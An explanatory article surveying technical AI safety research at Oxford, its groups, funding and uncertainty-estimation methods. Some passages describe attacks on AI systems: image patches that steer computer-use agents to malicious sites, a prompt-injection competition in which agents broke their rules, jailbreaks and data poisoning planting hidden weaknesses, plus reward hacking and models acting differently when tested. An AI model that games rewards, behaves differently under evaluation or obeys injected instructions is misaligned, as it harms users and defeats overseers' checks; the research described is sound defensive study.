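# Technical machine learning safety and robustness research at Oxford

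## Who does technical AI safety research at Oxford?

Technical AI safety research at the University of Oxford takes place mainly in two departments, Computer Science and Engineering Science. A smaller share takes place at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a social science department that also studies language models, the programs behind chatbots. Technical AI safety researchers study how AI systems fail and develop methods to predict, prevent or rule out those failures. They work on the systems themselves rather than the laws and policies that govern them. Most of these systems are built with machine learning, in which engineers give a program examples of a task instead of writing out rules for it. The program is usually a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic and can have billions of adjustable numbers, called weights.

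AI safety research at Oxford is spread across about ten groups, most of which had another speciality first, rather than based in a single laboratory. The University of Oxford's *MPLS AI People* lists about 65 AI researchers in the mathematical, physical and life sciences, but only three of them appear under "AI Ethics, Safety & Society". Two of these work on responsible innovation and human-centred web science, and the third, Marta Kwiatkowska, proves properties of computer systems. Philip Torr is listed under perception and robotics, although his is the only entry that gives "AI safety" as an expertise. Yarin Gal, Alessandro Abate, Jakob Foerster, Michael Wooldridge and Maike Osborne are listed under core methods, and David Parker and Christian Schroeder de Witt are not on the list.

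| Group | Led by | Department | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning (OATML) | Yarin Gal | Computer Science | Uncertainty in neural networks; attacks on language models |
| Quantitative Automated Verification and Synthesis (QAVAS) | Marta Kwiatkowska | Computer Science | Proofs about neural networks and other computing systems |
| Oxford Control and Verification (OXCAV) | Alessandro Abate | Computer Science | Proofs about systems that act and learn |
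| Parker's verification research | David Parker | Computer Science | Calculating the probability that a system fails |
| Wooldridge's multi-agent research | Michael Wooldridge | Computer Science | Interacting AI systems |
| Torr Vision Group (TVG) | Philip Torr | Engineering Science | Safety of image and language models and of agents |
| Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) | Jakob Foerster | Engineering Science | Learning by trial and error, often with several agents |
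| Oxford Witt Lab | Christian Schroeder de Witt | Engineering Science | Security of interacting AI agents |
| Osborne's machine learning group | Maike Osborne | Engineering Science | Probabilistic methods |
| Oxford Robotics Institute | Nick Hawes | Engineering Science | Robots that work outside the laboratory |
| OII researchers | No single leader | OII | Language models and their effects on society |

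### What the groups do

OATML listed five postdoctoral researchers and thirteen doctoral students in October 2026, not counting associate members. Yarin Gal is known for methods that let a neural network signal when its answer is little better than a guess. His publications on OATML's page *Yarin Gal* now also include attacks on the safeguards of language models. He advises the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

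Kwiatkowska, Abate and Parker all work on verification, which means checking by mathematical proof or exact calculation that a system meets its specification. QAVAS develops automated tools for this, and the Royal Society, in *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska FRS*, says she currently focuses on the safety and robustness of automated decisions in AI. Abate's group, OXCAV, combines verification with control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. Parker develops a program called PRISM. In *David Parker*, he traces it back to his doctoral thesis, and the Royal Society credits Kwiatkowska with leading its development. A user gives PRISM a model of, say, a car at a junction, which specifies the states the car can be in and the probability of moving from each to the next. PRISM then calculates the chance that the car ever enters the junction on red. If the probabilities in the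 model are wrong, the answer may be wrong too. Several recent papers by Parker, Abate and the doctoral student Yannik Schnitzer, listed in Parker's *Publications*, address this by seeking guarantees that hold even when the exact probabilities are unknown.

Wooldridge holds the Ashall Professorship of the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence. He studies multi-agent systems, which he defines in *Michael Wooldridge* as "systems composed of multiple interacting AI systems". He relies on logic and on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

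The Torr Vision Group, in Engineering Science, began in 2005 at Oxford Brookes, the city's other university, and moved to the University of Oxford in 2013. As of August 2026, it listed its two subjects as AI safety and AI for science. Its safety research covers models that generate text or images and agents that operate a computer or use websites. Jakob Foerster joined the department in 2021. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *Jakob Foerster*, describes his lab's current work as safe and scalable methods that combine large-scale training on data with search and trial and error. He earlier formulated the problem of zero-shot coordination, which is how to build agents that cooperate well with partners they never trained with. In an undated notice on his personal website, Foerster says he splits his time equally between FLAIR, his Oxford lab, and FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory.

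Schroeder de Witt's Witt Lab studies threats that arise when AI agents interact, such as secret messages between them. Oxford Sparks credits him with solving a 25-year-old open problem in steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking content (*Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship*, 2025). Osborne's group uses Bayesian methods, which express uncertainty as probabilities and update them as data arrive. She directs the doctoral training centre in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems, according to ELLIS Oxford's *Maike Osborne*.

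The Oxford Robotics Institute lists its director as the Professor of AI & Robotics, a title the university's list of AI researchers gives to Nick Hawes. The Royal Anniversary Trust's undated *University of Oxford* reports that the institute has 100 people in seven research groups and has run over 380 field trials in places from Icelandic volcanoes to Loch Ness. The Oxford Internet Institute has no comparable laboratory to join. Paul Röttger, who describes himself as a Departmental Lecturer there, studies the safety of language models and how AI may affect public opinion.

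The groups are less separate than they look in the table. Gal has published with Torr on attacks that use altered images, with Abate on how models keep learning as their data change, and with Schroeder de Witt on the limits of defending language models. Parker's papers from 2025 and 2026 include work with Kwiatkowska, Abate and Hawes.

### A program that reads road signs

One example illustrates most of the vocabulary these groups share. A program that receives a photograph of a road sign and returns a label such as "stop" or "speed limit 30" is a classifier, which means it sorts inputs into categories.

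Training starts from a collection of photographs that already carry the right labels. For an image x and weights w, the network computes a probability for every possible label; call the result f(x, w). A loss function L turns the gap between those probabilities and the true label y into a single number. Training is the search for weights that make the average loss small over all N photographs:

average loss = (1/N) × [L(f(x₁, w), y₁) + … + L(f(x_N, w), y_N)]

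After that the weights stay fixed. For a new photograph, the network's prediction is the label with the highest probability. Engineers often treat that probability as the network's confidence, although the formula doesn't ensure that predictions with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

Suppose a car's model trained only on photographs of British roads in summer, and the car then meets snow or a foreign design of sign. This difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift. A good score on other summer photographs is little evidence of how well the model will handle snow. Self-driving cars have the same problem with maps, and the University of Oxford's *Maike Osborne* credits her with methods that let a car work out when roadworks may have changed the road. Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs change, whether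 by accident or by design.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. *Are we safe in self-driving cars?* (Kwiatkowska, 2017) gives examples with traffic lights. The company Nexar had released over 18,000 dashboard photographs and challenged researchers to train networks that label each one red, green or no light. Kwiatkowska and her colleagues changed a single pixel in a photograph of a red light, and the winning network labelled it green, with 68%, 95% and 78% confidence in three such cases. Eleven white pixels in a photograph of a red light in Oxford made another network label it an "oven", and it made the same mistake when the researchers printed the altered picture and photographed it from several angles. Adversarial examples also carry over from one network to another, even one with a different design and different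 training data, so an attacker may not need a copy of the network in the car. These networks are nearly a decade old, and the cases don't show how often current systems fail.

How could anyone show that a photograph has no such weak spot? Trying out changes will not do it. A tiny colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with about 16.8 million possible colours per pixel, has some 17 billion one-pixel variants. With eleven pixels the number passes 10^100. Kwiatkowska's proposal was to prove, by computer, that no adversarial example exists in a neighbourhood of the image. Such a proof is a certificate. In symbols, where d(x, x′) measures how far the altered image x′ is from the original x, and ε is the largest change allowed:

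for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, the prediction for x′ equals the prediction for x

The guarantee depends on d and ε. If d counts changed pixels and ε is eleven, the certificate does not cover a change to twelve pixels or a photograph taken in snow. It also does not show that the original prediction was correct. A network that labels a stop sign an oven satisfies the formula if it gives the same label under every permitted change.

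The Nexar challenge also served as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method that lets researchers compare systems. The winning system still failed on a one-pixel change. Its score measured performance only on the photographs in the set, which included no altered ones.

A program that drives a car is an AI agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. One way to build an agent is reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. If the designer gives one point for each metre driven and takes away a hundred for a crash, the agent might score best by circling an empty car park for ever. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward goes up while the designer gets less of what she wanted.

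A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and further training makes it follow instructions and refuse some of them. A vision-language model also takes images. Developers turn such a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a computer's mouse and keyboard. A trick similar to the one with the traffic light can work on these agents. In work listed by OATML, Lukas Aichberger and colleagues, including Gal and Torr, altered small patches of images so that an agent whose screenshot contained one would take a harmful action, such as opening a malicious website. The patch could sit in a desktop background, and it worked across different user requests and screen layouts.

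### Reliability, security and alignment

People who call a system safe can mean at least three different things. One is reliability, the absence of accidental errors such as a classifier mislabelling a snow-covered stop sign. The natural measure of reliability is the system's average failure rate in the conditions where it is actually used.

Security is the absence of failure under attack, and an average failure rate can be a very misleading measure of it. Andy Zou and colleagues, again including Gal, ran a public competition in which people tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic settings. Participants used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the material an agent processes. They made 1.8 million attempts, and over 60,000 succeeded, about one in thirty. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-thirty chance of success,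 the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 97%. The real attempts were not independent, but the result was similar. For most of the forbidden behaviours, nearly every agent broke its rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Security therefore depends on whether an attacker can find any input that works, and the Nexar winner shows that a network can do well on average and still be vulnerable to such an input.

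Alignment means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. The car in the car park reads every sign correctly and nobody is attacking it, but it has the wrong goal, which better perception would not fix.

These problems need different remedies. More photographs of snowy signs should make the classifier more reliable, but they help much less against an opponent who searches for the network's remaining errors, and they don't fix a reward based on distance. Schroeder de Witt's lab aims at what the University of Oxford, in *Christian Schroeder de Witt*, calls technical assurance, meaning auditable evidence that a system "will behave within specified safety and security bounds", even against an adversary. That covers reliability and security, but someone still has to specify the bounds, and a system can stay within bounds that were badly chosen.

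Some failures, such as jailbreaks, are hard to classify. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help it was trained to refuse, for example with a weapon. To the developer this is a security failure, because the user attacked a safeguard. But the model did what the user intended, so whether it was aligned depends on whose intentions count, which the definition leaves open.

By their own accounts, the Oxford groups lean towards reliability and security. The Torr Vision Group lists explainability, guardrails, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), security and robustness as its AI safety topics. Alignment in the narrow sense is easier to find in Abate's group. One prize-winning OXCAV paper from 2022 describes a method meant to stop agents from causing side effects while they complete a task, by penalising them according to a measure of their impact. Another,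 by Joar Skalse and Abate, examines what happens when the assumptions behind inverse reinforcement learning are wrong. This technique uses someone's behaviour to infer the reward they seem to be pursuing.

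## Why did these groups start calling their work AI safety?

The best-documented reason is that people began using machine learning where its mistakes could hurt someone, and the Oxford groups already had methods for studying those mistakes. Some researchers also worry about much more advanced AI, and funders now offer money for work labelled as safety. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered, because few researchers wrote down their reasons at the time.

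### How the descriptions changed

Yarin Gal used the label before he came to Oxford. His Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), includes a discussion of AI safety that he listed in October 2016 as previously unpublished. He applied the term to any situation in which people hand control to an automated system whose mistakes could threaten lives. His examples included cancer detection, self-driving cars and nuclear power plants, and he added high-frequency trading, where a mistake could damage whole economies. He acknowledged that most people in the field meant something else by the term. They mostly studied reinforcement learning and problems such as reward hacking. Gal was concerned with models that give the wrong output for an input.

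One of Gal's examples is a website that identifies dog breeds from photographs. If a user uploads a picture of a cat, he wanted the program to warn that the picture is unlike anything it trained on. A car's vision system could use the same kind of warning to ask the driver to take over. A revised copy of the thesis cites the first death in a car with assisted driving, in which a component failed to distinguish the white side of a trailer from a bright sky. In a 2017 post with the same title as the thesis, magfrump, a user of the forum LessWrong, described the opening chapter as a discussion of "practical near term AI safety".

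The label did not come into regular use at once. OATML's summaries of its blog posts from 2019 to 2021 often mention danger and trust, but none contains the phrase "AI safety". In July 2019 Zac Kenton, Angelos Filos and Gal wrote about reinforcement learning, the area Gal had set apart three years earlier. They wanted agents to recognise familiar dangers in unfamiliar settings, as a person knows not to touch a hot oven in a room she has never entered. In May 2020 Gal and six co-authors published an unofficial guide to the impact statements that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had begun to require with every paper.

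The June 2021 post "Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car" discussed a model that matches images with text. In it, Gal warned that very large models trained on web data could harm the applications people build on them, because their robustness depends so heavily on how the data was selected. This was the old problem of distribution shift in a new kind of model that many developers could reuse.

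Philip Torr's group changed its vocabulary more visibly. In 2021 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, awarded him a Turing AI fellowship. The University of Oxford announced that he would create a centre to make deep learning "reliable, robust and deployable", and didn't mention safety. By 2026 the Torr Vision Group listed AI safety as the first of its two subjects. The group says it is interested in safety because "many of our advances move from theory to real-world" use. It now treats robustness as one of several safety topics, which also include its work with the BBC on tools that detect deepfakes and factual errors in news and explain their results.

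Other people have also begun to describe Jakob Foerster's work in terms of safety. The summary of Robohub's *Learning for Collaboration, Not Competition with Jakob Foerster* (2022) describes using uncertainty to create "robust algorithms" that work outside games. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative now calls zero-shot coordination, a problem he formulated before he returned to Oxford, "a crucial step towards safe human-AI coordination".

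### Old methods and new systems

A project that Lin Li and Gal began in March 2026 shows how directly an older method can carry over to chatbots. It uses adversarial training. Instead of making the loss small on the inputs as they stand, this method looks for the change to each input that makes the loss largest, and then adjusts the weights w to reduce that worst loss:

choose w to minimise the average of [the largest value of L(f(h + δ, w), y) over all δ in R]

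Here h is the starting point, δ is the change and R is the set of changes the imagined attacker may make. For a road sign, h is the photograph, y is the correct label and R might contain all small changes to the pixels. In Li and Gal's project, h is the list of numbers that represents a prompt inside a language model, and y is a refusal when the prompt is harmful.

Choosing R is the difficult part, because some changes to the model's internal numbers correspond to no prompt that anyone could type. Training against those changes prepares the model for impossible attacks, and may make it perform worse or refuse harmless requests. According to the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety*, the researchers plan to search only states that real prompts can reach. Within that limit, they would search further from known harmful prompts than existing methods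 usually do.

Alessandro Abate and Maike Osborne also describe safety as an application of what they already knew. In the Future of Life Institute's *Alessandro Abate*, Abate traces his concern to formal verification, which engineers use in aeronautics, space and critical infrastructure. In her statement for the same organisation, Osborne proposes to apply Bayesian inference to AI systems themselves.

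This explains why the groups were able to work on AI safety, but not why they chose to. Osborne could have kept applying Bayesian methods to other things.

### Worries about advanced AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that opposes developing AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, runs a community for researchers in AI existential safety. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines that field as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral importance.

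Abate, Osborne, Torr and Fazl Barez are the Oxford faculty members in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*. Osborne calls AI "a real existential threat", while Abate says that it is "perhaps draconian" to think about existential risks now, but that engineers should be aware that AI's reach may escalate. Membership is an imperfect guide to belief, since the institute invites professors to join if they want funding for students or postdoctoral researchers. Gal, Foerster and Michael Wooldridge are not on the faculty list, but they may still be interested in the question. Oxford Talks' page *Professor Jakob Foerster* lists him as a speaker at a November 2023 event on whether the existential threat of AI was "overhyped".

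Younger researchers may have brought the concern with them, since some clearly had it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Lewis Hammond*, the Oxford researcher says that AI broadly more capable than humans may pose an existential risk. Hammond studies multi-agent systems with game theory and formal methods, which Wooldridge and Abate also use. The institute's *Linas Marius Nasvytis* lists cooperative AI and value alignment as Nasvytis's main interests in existential safety. The bibliography dblp's *Jakob N. Foerster* includes a 2024 paper by Nasvytis, Foerster, Christian Schroeder de Witt and others on how reinforcement learning agents can detect that they are outside the conditions they trained in. This is close to Gal's problem with the cat.

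These cases show that people worried about existential risk worked alongside the established groups, but not who influenced whom. The contact dates back to at least 2020, when Gal's co-authors on the guide included Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, and Allan Dafoe, who studied AI governance at Oxford.

### What the grants paid for

The evidence that funding explains the label is mixed. If it did, we would expect safety funding to have arrived before the groups adopted the name, and to have been large compared with what they could get for other work.

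| Date | Funder | Recipient | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | UKRI | Torr | £3.06 million | Robust and reliable deep learning |
| 2021 | UKRI | Wooldridge | £3.63 million | Models of interacting agents, including market crashes |
| 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | Torr | Part of over $18 million for 28 people | An AI assistant for historians |
| 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | Schroeder de Witt | Part of the same sum | Security of interacting AI agents |
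| March 2026 to July 2027 | Coefficient Giving | Li and Gal | $371,000 | Safeguards of language models |
| Until June 2027 | Coefficient Giving | Adel Bibi and Torr | Undisclosed | Attacks hidden in images |
| June 2026 | UKRI | Foerster's BOLD Lab | Part of up to £60 million | Cheaper and more dependable AI |
| November 2026 | UKRI | Jocelyn Monroe | Part of over £39 million for 20 people | Trustworthy AI for detecting rare events |

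Coefficient Giving, a US philanthropic organisation that used the name Open Philanthropy until 2025, funds the two projects that fit the explanation best. The grant to Li and Gal is worth about £274,000. Bibi and Torr want to know why images that hijack one model often fail on another, and whether the reason is poor attack techniques or something more fundamental. Much of their money will buy access to commercial AI models, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems*. Without it, they could hardly test the systems that people use, so the grant affects what they study as well as what they call it.

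But UKRI had already given Torr about eleven times as much as Li and Gal received, for robustness work that didn't need to be called safety. The Schmidt Sciences fellowships are also evidence against explaining the label by money alone. The University of Oxford reported that the programme supported Schroeder de Witt's work on the security of AI agents. Torr won a fellowship in the same round and used it for what he called his "dream project", an AI system that helps historians test competing explanations of the past.

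The British government's recent spending at Oxford has gone largely to aims other than AI safety. According to the University of Oxford's *BOLD Fellow* (2026), BOLD, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, brings together more than 80 researchers from Oxford, University College London (UCL) and Imperial College. Government funding of £60 million covers BOLD and a second lab, led by UCL. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, ministers emphasise lower costs, wider use and less reliance on other countries.

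Indaco reports in *Professor Monroe awarded Turing AI fellowship* that Monroe, a physicist, is one of two Oxford academics among the new Turing AI Fellows. Seventeen of the twenty fellowships support interdisciplinary work. UKRI says Monroe will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI that can identify extremely rare events. That resembles the safety groups' work, but it comes from particle physics and UKRI doesn't call it AI safety.

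Funding can't explain how the label began, since Gal was using it in 2016. It may explain some of the label's spread after 2022, when the government also began to recruit safety researchers, including Gal. The philanthropic grants in the table came too late to be why the groups adopted the label, though they are a reason to keep it.

### Could the label cover ordinary research?

Richard Ren and colleagues raised this objection in *Safetywashing* (2024). They compared many language models' scores on safety benchmarks with measures of general capability and found that the two often rose together. A developer could build a larger model for commercial reasons and present its higher safety score as progress on safety.

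In uncertainty research, for example, a common measure of probabilistic predictions is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the model gives to its answer and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always states 95% and is right 95% of the time. Both state exactly the right confidence, but the first scores 0.24 and the second scores 0.0475. The second model does about five times better on this measure of uncertainty only because it makes fewer mistakes.

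Some work at Oxford clearly adds to what AI can do. Besides safety, the Torr Vision Group works on AI for science, where it aims to build systems that carry out nearly the whole scientific method with minimal human supervision. Foerster says that BOLD will look for ways to build AI that are "better aligned with human needs", more efficient and more open. Neither is a clear case of safetywashing, since the Torr group lists its science separately from its safety work and the government promoted BOLD on cost and usefulness.

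Reliability research can improve safety even when it also improves capability. A classifier that misreads fewer road signs makes a car safer, even if the manufacturer wanted it for other reasons. A better test of whether a project contributes to safety is whether the improvement would have come anyway as models grew. In one study by OATML, the company Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a language model, whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion. Because greater size gave no protection, a defence against this attack would pass the test. Li and Gal's project could also pass if it reduced successful attacks without increasing needless refusals. Each project has to be judged separately, and a heading on a group's website is weak evidence either way.

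### Osborne and Wooldridge on existential risk

Osborne, who founded the Bayesian Governance Lab at Oxford, believes that as an AI researcher she has a duty to address the existential threat. She also says that AI needs to be safer today, in areas such as healthcare and defence. She is most concerned that people's ability to build AI systems is improving faster than their ability to measure them. She considers the most consequential case to be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Their abilities could then grow faster than humans can oversee. She wants to know whether anyone could tell that this was happening, how soon, and with what confidence.

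Osborne doubts that benchmark scores can answer this. The usual statistical methods treat a system as fixed, but AI systems learn and may alter the processes that build them. They may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. She would instead update an estimate of a system's abilities after each measurement, and choose the next one by weighing what it could reveal against the resources it would take. She wants safety claims to have an expiry date, because developers keep changing their systems. AI companies have promised to take certain precautions if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and she points out that these promises depend on someone noticing when that happens.

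Wooldridge gives the existential scenario much less weight. In his popular history *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), he lists a takeover by superintelligent machines among the ways people imagine AI going wrong, and unemployment, biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and fake news among the ways he thinks it might actually go wrong. He argues that more computing power would not by itself produce human-level intelligence. His doubts don't extend to every kind of catastrophe, and his Turing fellowship supports research on flash crashes, sudden collapses in financial markets. A market of simple trading programs can crash without any of them being intelligent.

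Wooldridge's point about computing power doesn't answer Osborne's worry, which is about AI that does research, whatever hardware it runs on. He also wrote the book before ChatGPT was released in 2022, so it can't be a reply to her current case. But Osborne's statement gives no probability or date for an existential catastrophe, and its case that runaway progress would be hard to detect is stronger than its case that such progress is likely.

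Evidence about how much AI systems speed up AI research would help settle the disagreement. If each generation sped up the development of the next with little human help, Osborne's concern would become much more pressing. If human judgement or slow experiments still limited the pace, Wooldridge's priorities would look better. Someone who shares his doubts could still want her measurements, since they might show progress levelling off, but would probably spend less of a limited research budget on them.

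## Can a model tell when it does not know?

A model can tell when it does not know, up to a point. Yarin Gal and his colleagues developed methods that run a model several times and measure how much its answers differ. Disagreement among the answers is a good sign that the model is guessing, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

### A distribution over weights

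Gal gives the example of a user who uploads a picture of a cat to a website that identifies dog breeds. The site's network has one fixed value for each weight, so it computes a single set of probabilities and might well assign 99% to "terrier". According to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), training only determines how the network treats pictures similar to its training photographs. On other pictures, it extrapolates, and the final step, which converts raw outputs into probabilities, can turn an arbitrary extrapolation into near-certainty.

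Many settings of the weights would fit the dog photographs about equally well, and they would probably disagree about the cat. A Bayesian neural network keeps all of them. It starts with a prior p(w), which assigns a probability to every setting w, and updates it on the training data D using Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

Here p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the correct labels, so weights that fit the labels well gain probability. The result, p(w | D), is called the posterior. For a new image x, the prediction is the average of f(x, w) over all w, weighted by the posterior.

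Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a useful network, because the term p(D) adds up the fit of every possible setting of the weights. If each weight could take only ten values, a network with a million weights would have 10^1,000,000 settings. Researchers therefore look for a simpler distribution that is close to the posterior. Earlier approximations often stored two numbers for each weight, an average and a spread, which doubled the size of the network and slowed training.

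### Monte Carlo dropout

Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, then both at Cambridge, found a cheaper approximation in a technique that engineers already used. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, the small calculators that make up each layer, at every step of training. This discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch every unit back on once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random switching:

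1. Run the image through the network with a random selection of units off, and record the probabilities.
2. Repeat this with a new random selection each time.
3. Average the results to get the prediction, and measure how much they vary to get the uncertainty.

Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout approximates the posterior of a Bayesian model called a deep Gaussian process. In effect, training picks the closest match to that posterior from a restricted family of distributions over weights. The method therefore works on networks already trained with dropout, without retraining, and ten passes through the network can give a reasonable average.

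Gal and Ghahramani rotated a handwritten 1 through twelve positions and ran each image through a digit-reading network 100 times. The network labelled the first five images as 1s, the next two as 5s and the last five as 7s. For the two images labelled as 5s, the results varied so widely between passes that they would have expected the program to ask a person.

They also had networks extrapolate carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the data, an ordinary network predicted a senseless value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout's prediction was no better, but its large spread signalled uncertainty. The spread kept growing away from the data with one common type of unit and levelled off with another. Engineers usually choose between these types for other reasons.

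Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with two specialised Bayesian methods on ten standard datasets, and dropout gave the correct values the highest probability on all of them. The test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so this is little evidence of how dropout handles unfamiliar inputs such as the cat. In reinforcement learning, a simulated agent that used the spread of dropout's predictions to decide when to explore reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored at random took 175.

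### Is it a real posterior?

A real posterior narrows as evidence accumulates. Suppose someone with no prior opinion about a coin sees 7 heads in 10 tosses. Her posterior for the coin's chance of heads should have a standard deviation of about 0.13, falling to about 0.014 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses.

Dropout doesn't reliably do this. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that training on many copies of the same data leaves the spread of the passes unchanged. Copying every photograph doesn't change the average loss, so the same weights minimise it, and the dropout rate stays the same because the engineer sets it in advance. The paper describes this case as somewhat contrived, but *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) finds a similar result for a simple network without copied data. The spread in that network depends on the dropout rate, the size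 of the network and the size of the number it predicts, but not on the amount of data. An estimate of 1,000 would therefore look ten times as uncertain as an estimate of 100, however much data supported each.

The distribution may also have the wrong shape. According to *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), dropout always produces a distribution with several peaks, even when the true posterior has one. For example, two weights that are each either on or off have only four possible settings.

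Gal's own group had made a related criticism. In a post for OATML in April 2020, Sebastian Farquhar, Maike Osborne and Gal wrote that most Bayesian methods that work on large networks give posteriors with "discrete support", which makes them unsuitable for Bayesian updating. Dropout is one such method, because it can switch parts of a network on and off in only a finite number of patterns. New data can move probability between those patterns but never to a setting outside them. The three proposed a different distribution, called a Radial BNN. In November, Farquhar, Lewis Smith and Gal argued that simple approximations work better as networks grow, because the network's complexity makes up for a crude distribution over its weights.

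So the claim that dropout yields a posterior is weak. The method may still be useful for measuring, with little compute, how much a prediction depends on particular units. Engineers have to test in each application, above all in vehicles, whether it gives warnings on the right inputs.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. In its example, a weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may estimate it at 20% but hardly trust that estimate because she has little data.

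Researchers usually measure both with entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally likely. For a yes/no question with probability p of "yes", it is:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for a yes/no question is 0.69 nats. The total then divides as follows:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the separate predictions + mutual information

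The average entropy represents the aleatoric part and the mutual information the epistemic part. Mutual information measures how much someone would learn about the answer by finding out which weights are right. It is zero when every pass gives the same probabilities. Here is the calculation for two passes of a network that answers "Is this a dog?"

| Probability of "yes" in the two passes | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
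|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

(The top row adds up to 0.70 because of rounding.) When the passes give 0.9 and 0.1, their predictions are fairly confident but conflict, so more labelled photographs might help. When both give 0.5, both predictions indicate an ambiguous picture, and a sharper one may be the only remedy. The total uncertainty is the same in both cases. If both passes give 0.9 but the picture shows a cat, the mutual information is still zero, and nothing warns the user of the error.

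Researchers also use mutual information, in a score called BALD, to decide which photographs to pay people to label. In 2019 OATML published BatchBALD, which chooses a whole batch at a time and avoids paying for near-duplicates.

### Is the split coherent?

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use the two words for too many different things. "Aleatoric", for example, can mean the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the average entropy in the formula above, or the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and these can all differ. The paper appeared at a leading conference in 2025, and its first author is at Oxford and has published with Gal's group. One of its main criticisms is of a 2017 paper by Alex Kendall and Gal.

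For example, suppose a model of a coin gives equal probability to every possible chance of heads. The formula divides its 0.69 nats of uncertainty about the next toss into 0.50 aleatoric and 0.19 epistemic. In the long run, tossing the coin will remove all 0.69 nats if it has two heads and none if it is fair. The epistemic part is only the model's prediction of how much uncertainty more data will remove, and that prediction can be badly wrong when the model has seen little data. Bickford Smith and colleagues found large errors of this kind even in very simple models that were guaranteed to converge to the truth with enough data.

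One proposal starts from the decision someone has to make and the loss a mistake would cause, and defines her uncertainty as the loss she expects from her best available choice. If the loss is the squared error, this equals the variance. If she has to state probabilities and the score is logarithmic, it equals the entropy. How much of the uncertainty new data would remove depends on how people collect the data. For example, more photographs of summer roads may do little to reduce a car's uncertainty in snow.

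The equation still holds despite this criticism, because it is an identity, but low mutual information doesn't imply that more data won't help. Mutual information is still a good way to choose what to label. In experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, it did better than total entropy at this, although it was a worse estimate of how much uncertainty would disappear in the long run. They suggest that it works because it tracks what the model will learn from the next few labels. The argument over terminology has continued since their paper. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects in its title the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as reducible uncertainty.

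### From wordings to meanings

Uncertainty is harder to measure in language models than in image classifiers because a question can have many right answers that differ only in wording, whereas a picture of a terrier has one right label. A model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris" is uncertain about the wording, not the answer.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty over meanings. It needs no dropout and no change to the model:

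1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true then so is the other. A second language model judges this, with the question in view.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.

In symbols, where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c:

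semantic entropy = −[p(c₁) ln p(c₁) + p(c₂) ln p(c₂) + …]

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It is Paris" with 0.3 and "Lyon" with 0.2. The entropy over the three strings is 1.03 nats. The first two answers entail each other, so there are two meanings, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is 0.50 nats. Someone who can't see the model's probabilities can count answers instead. If eight answers out of ten mean Paris and two mean Lyon, the semantic entropy is again 0.50 nats.

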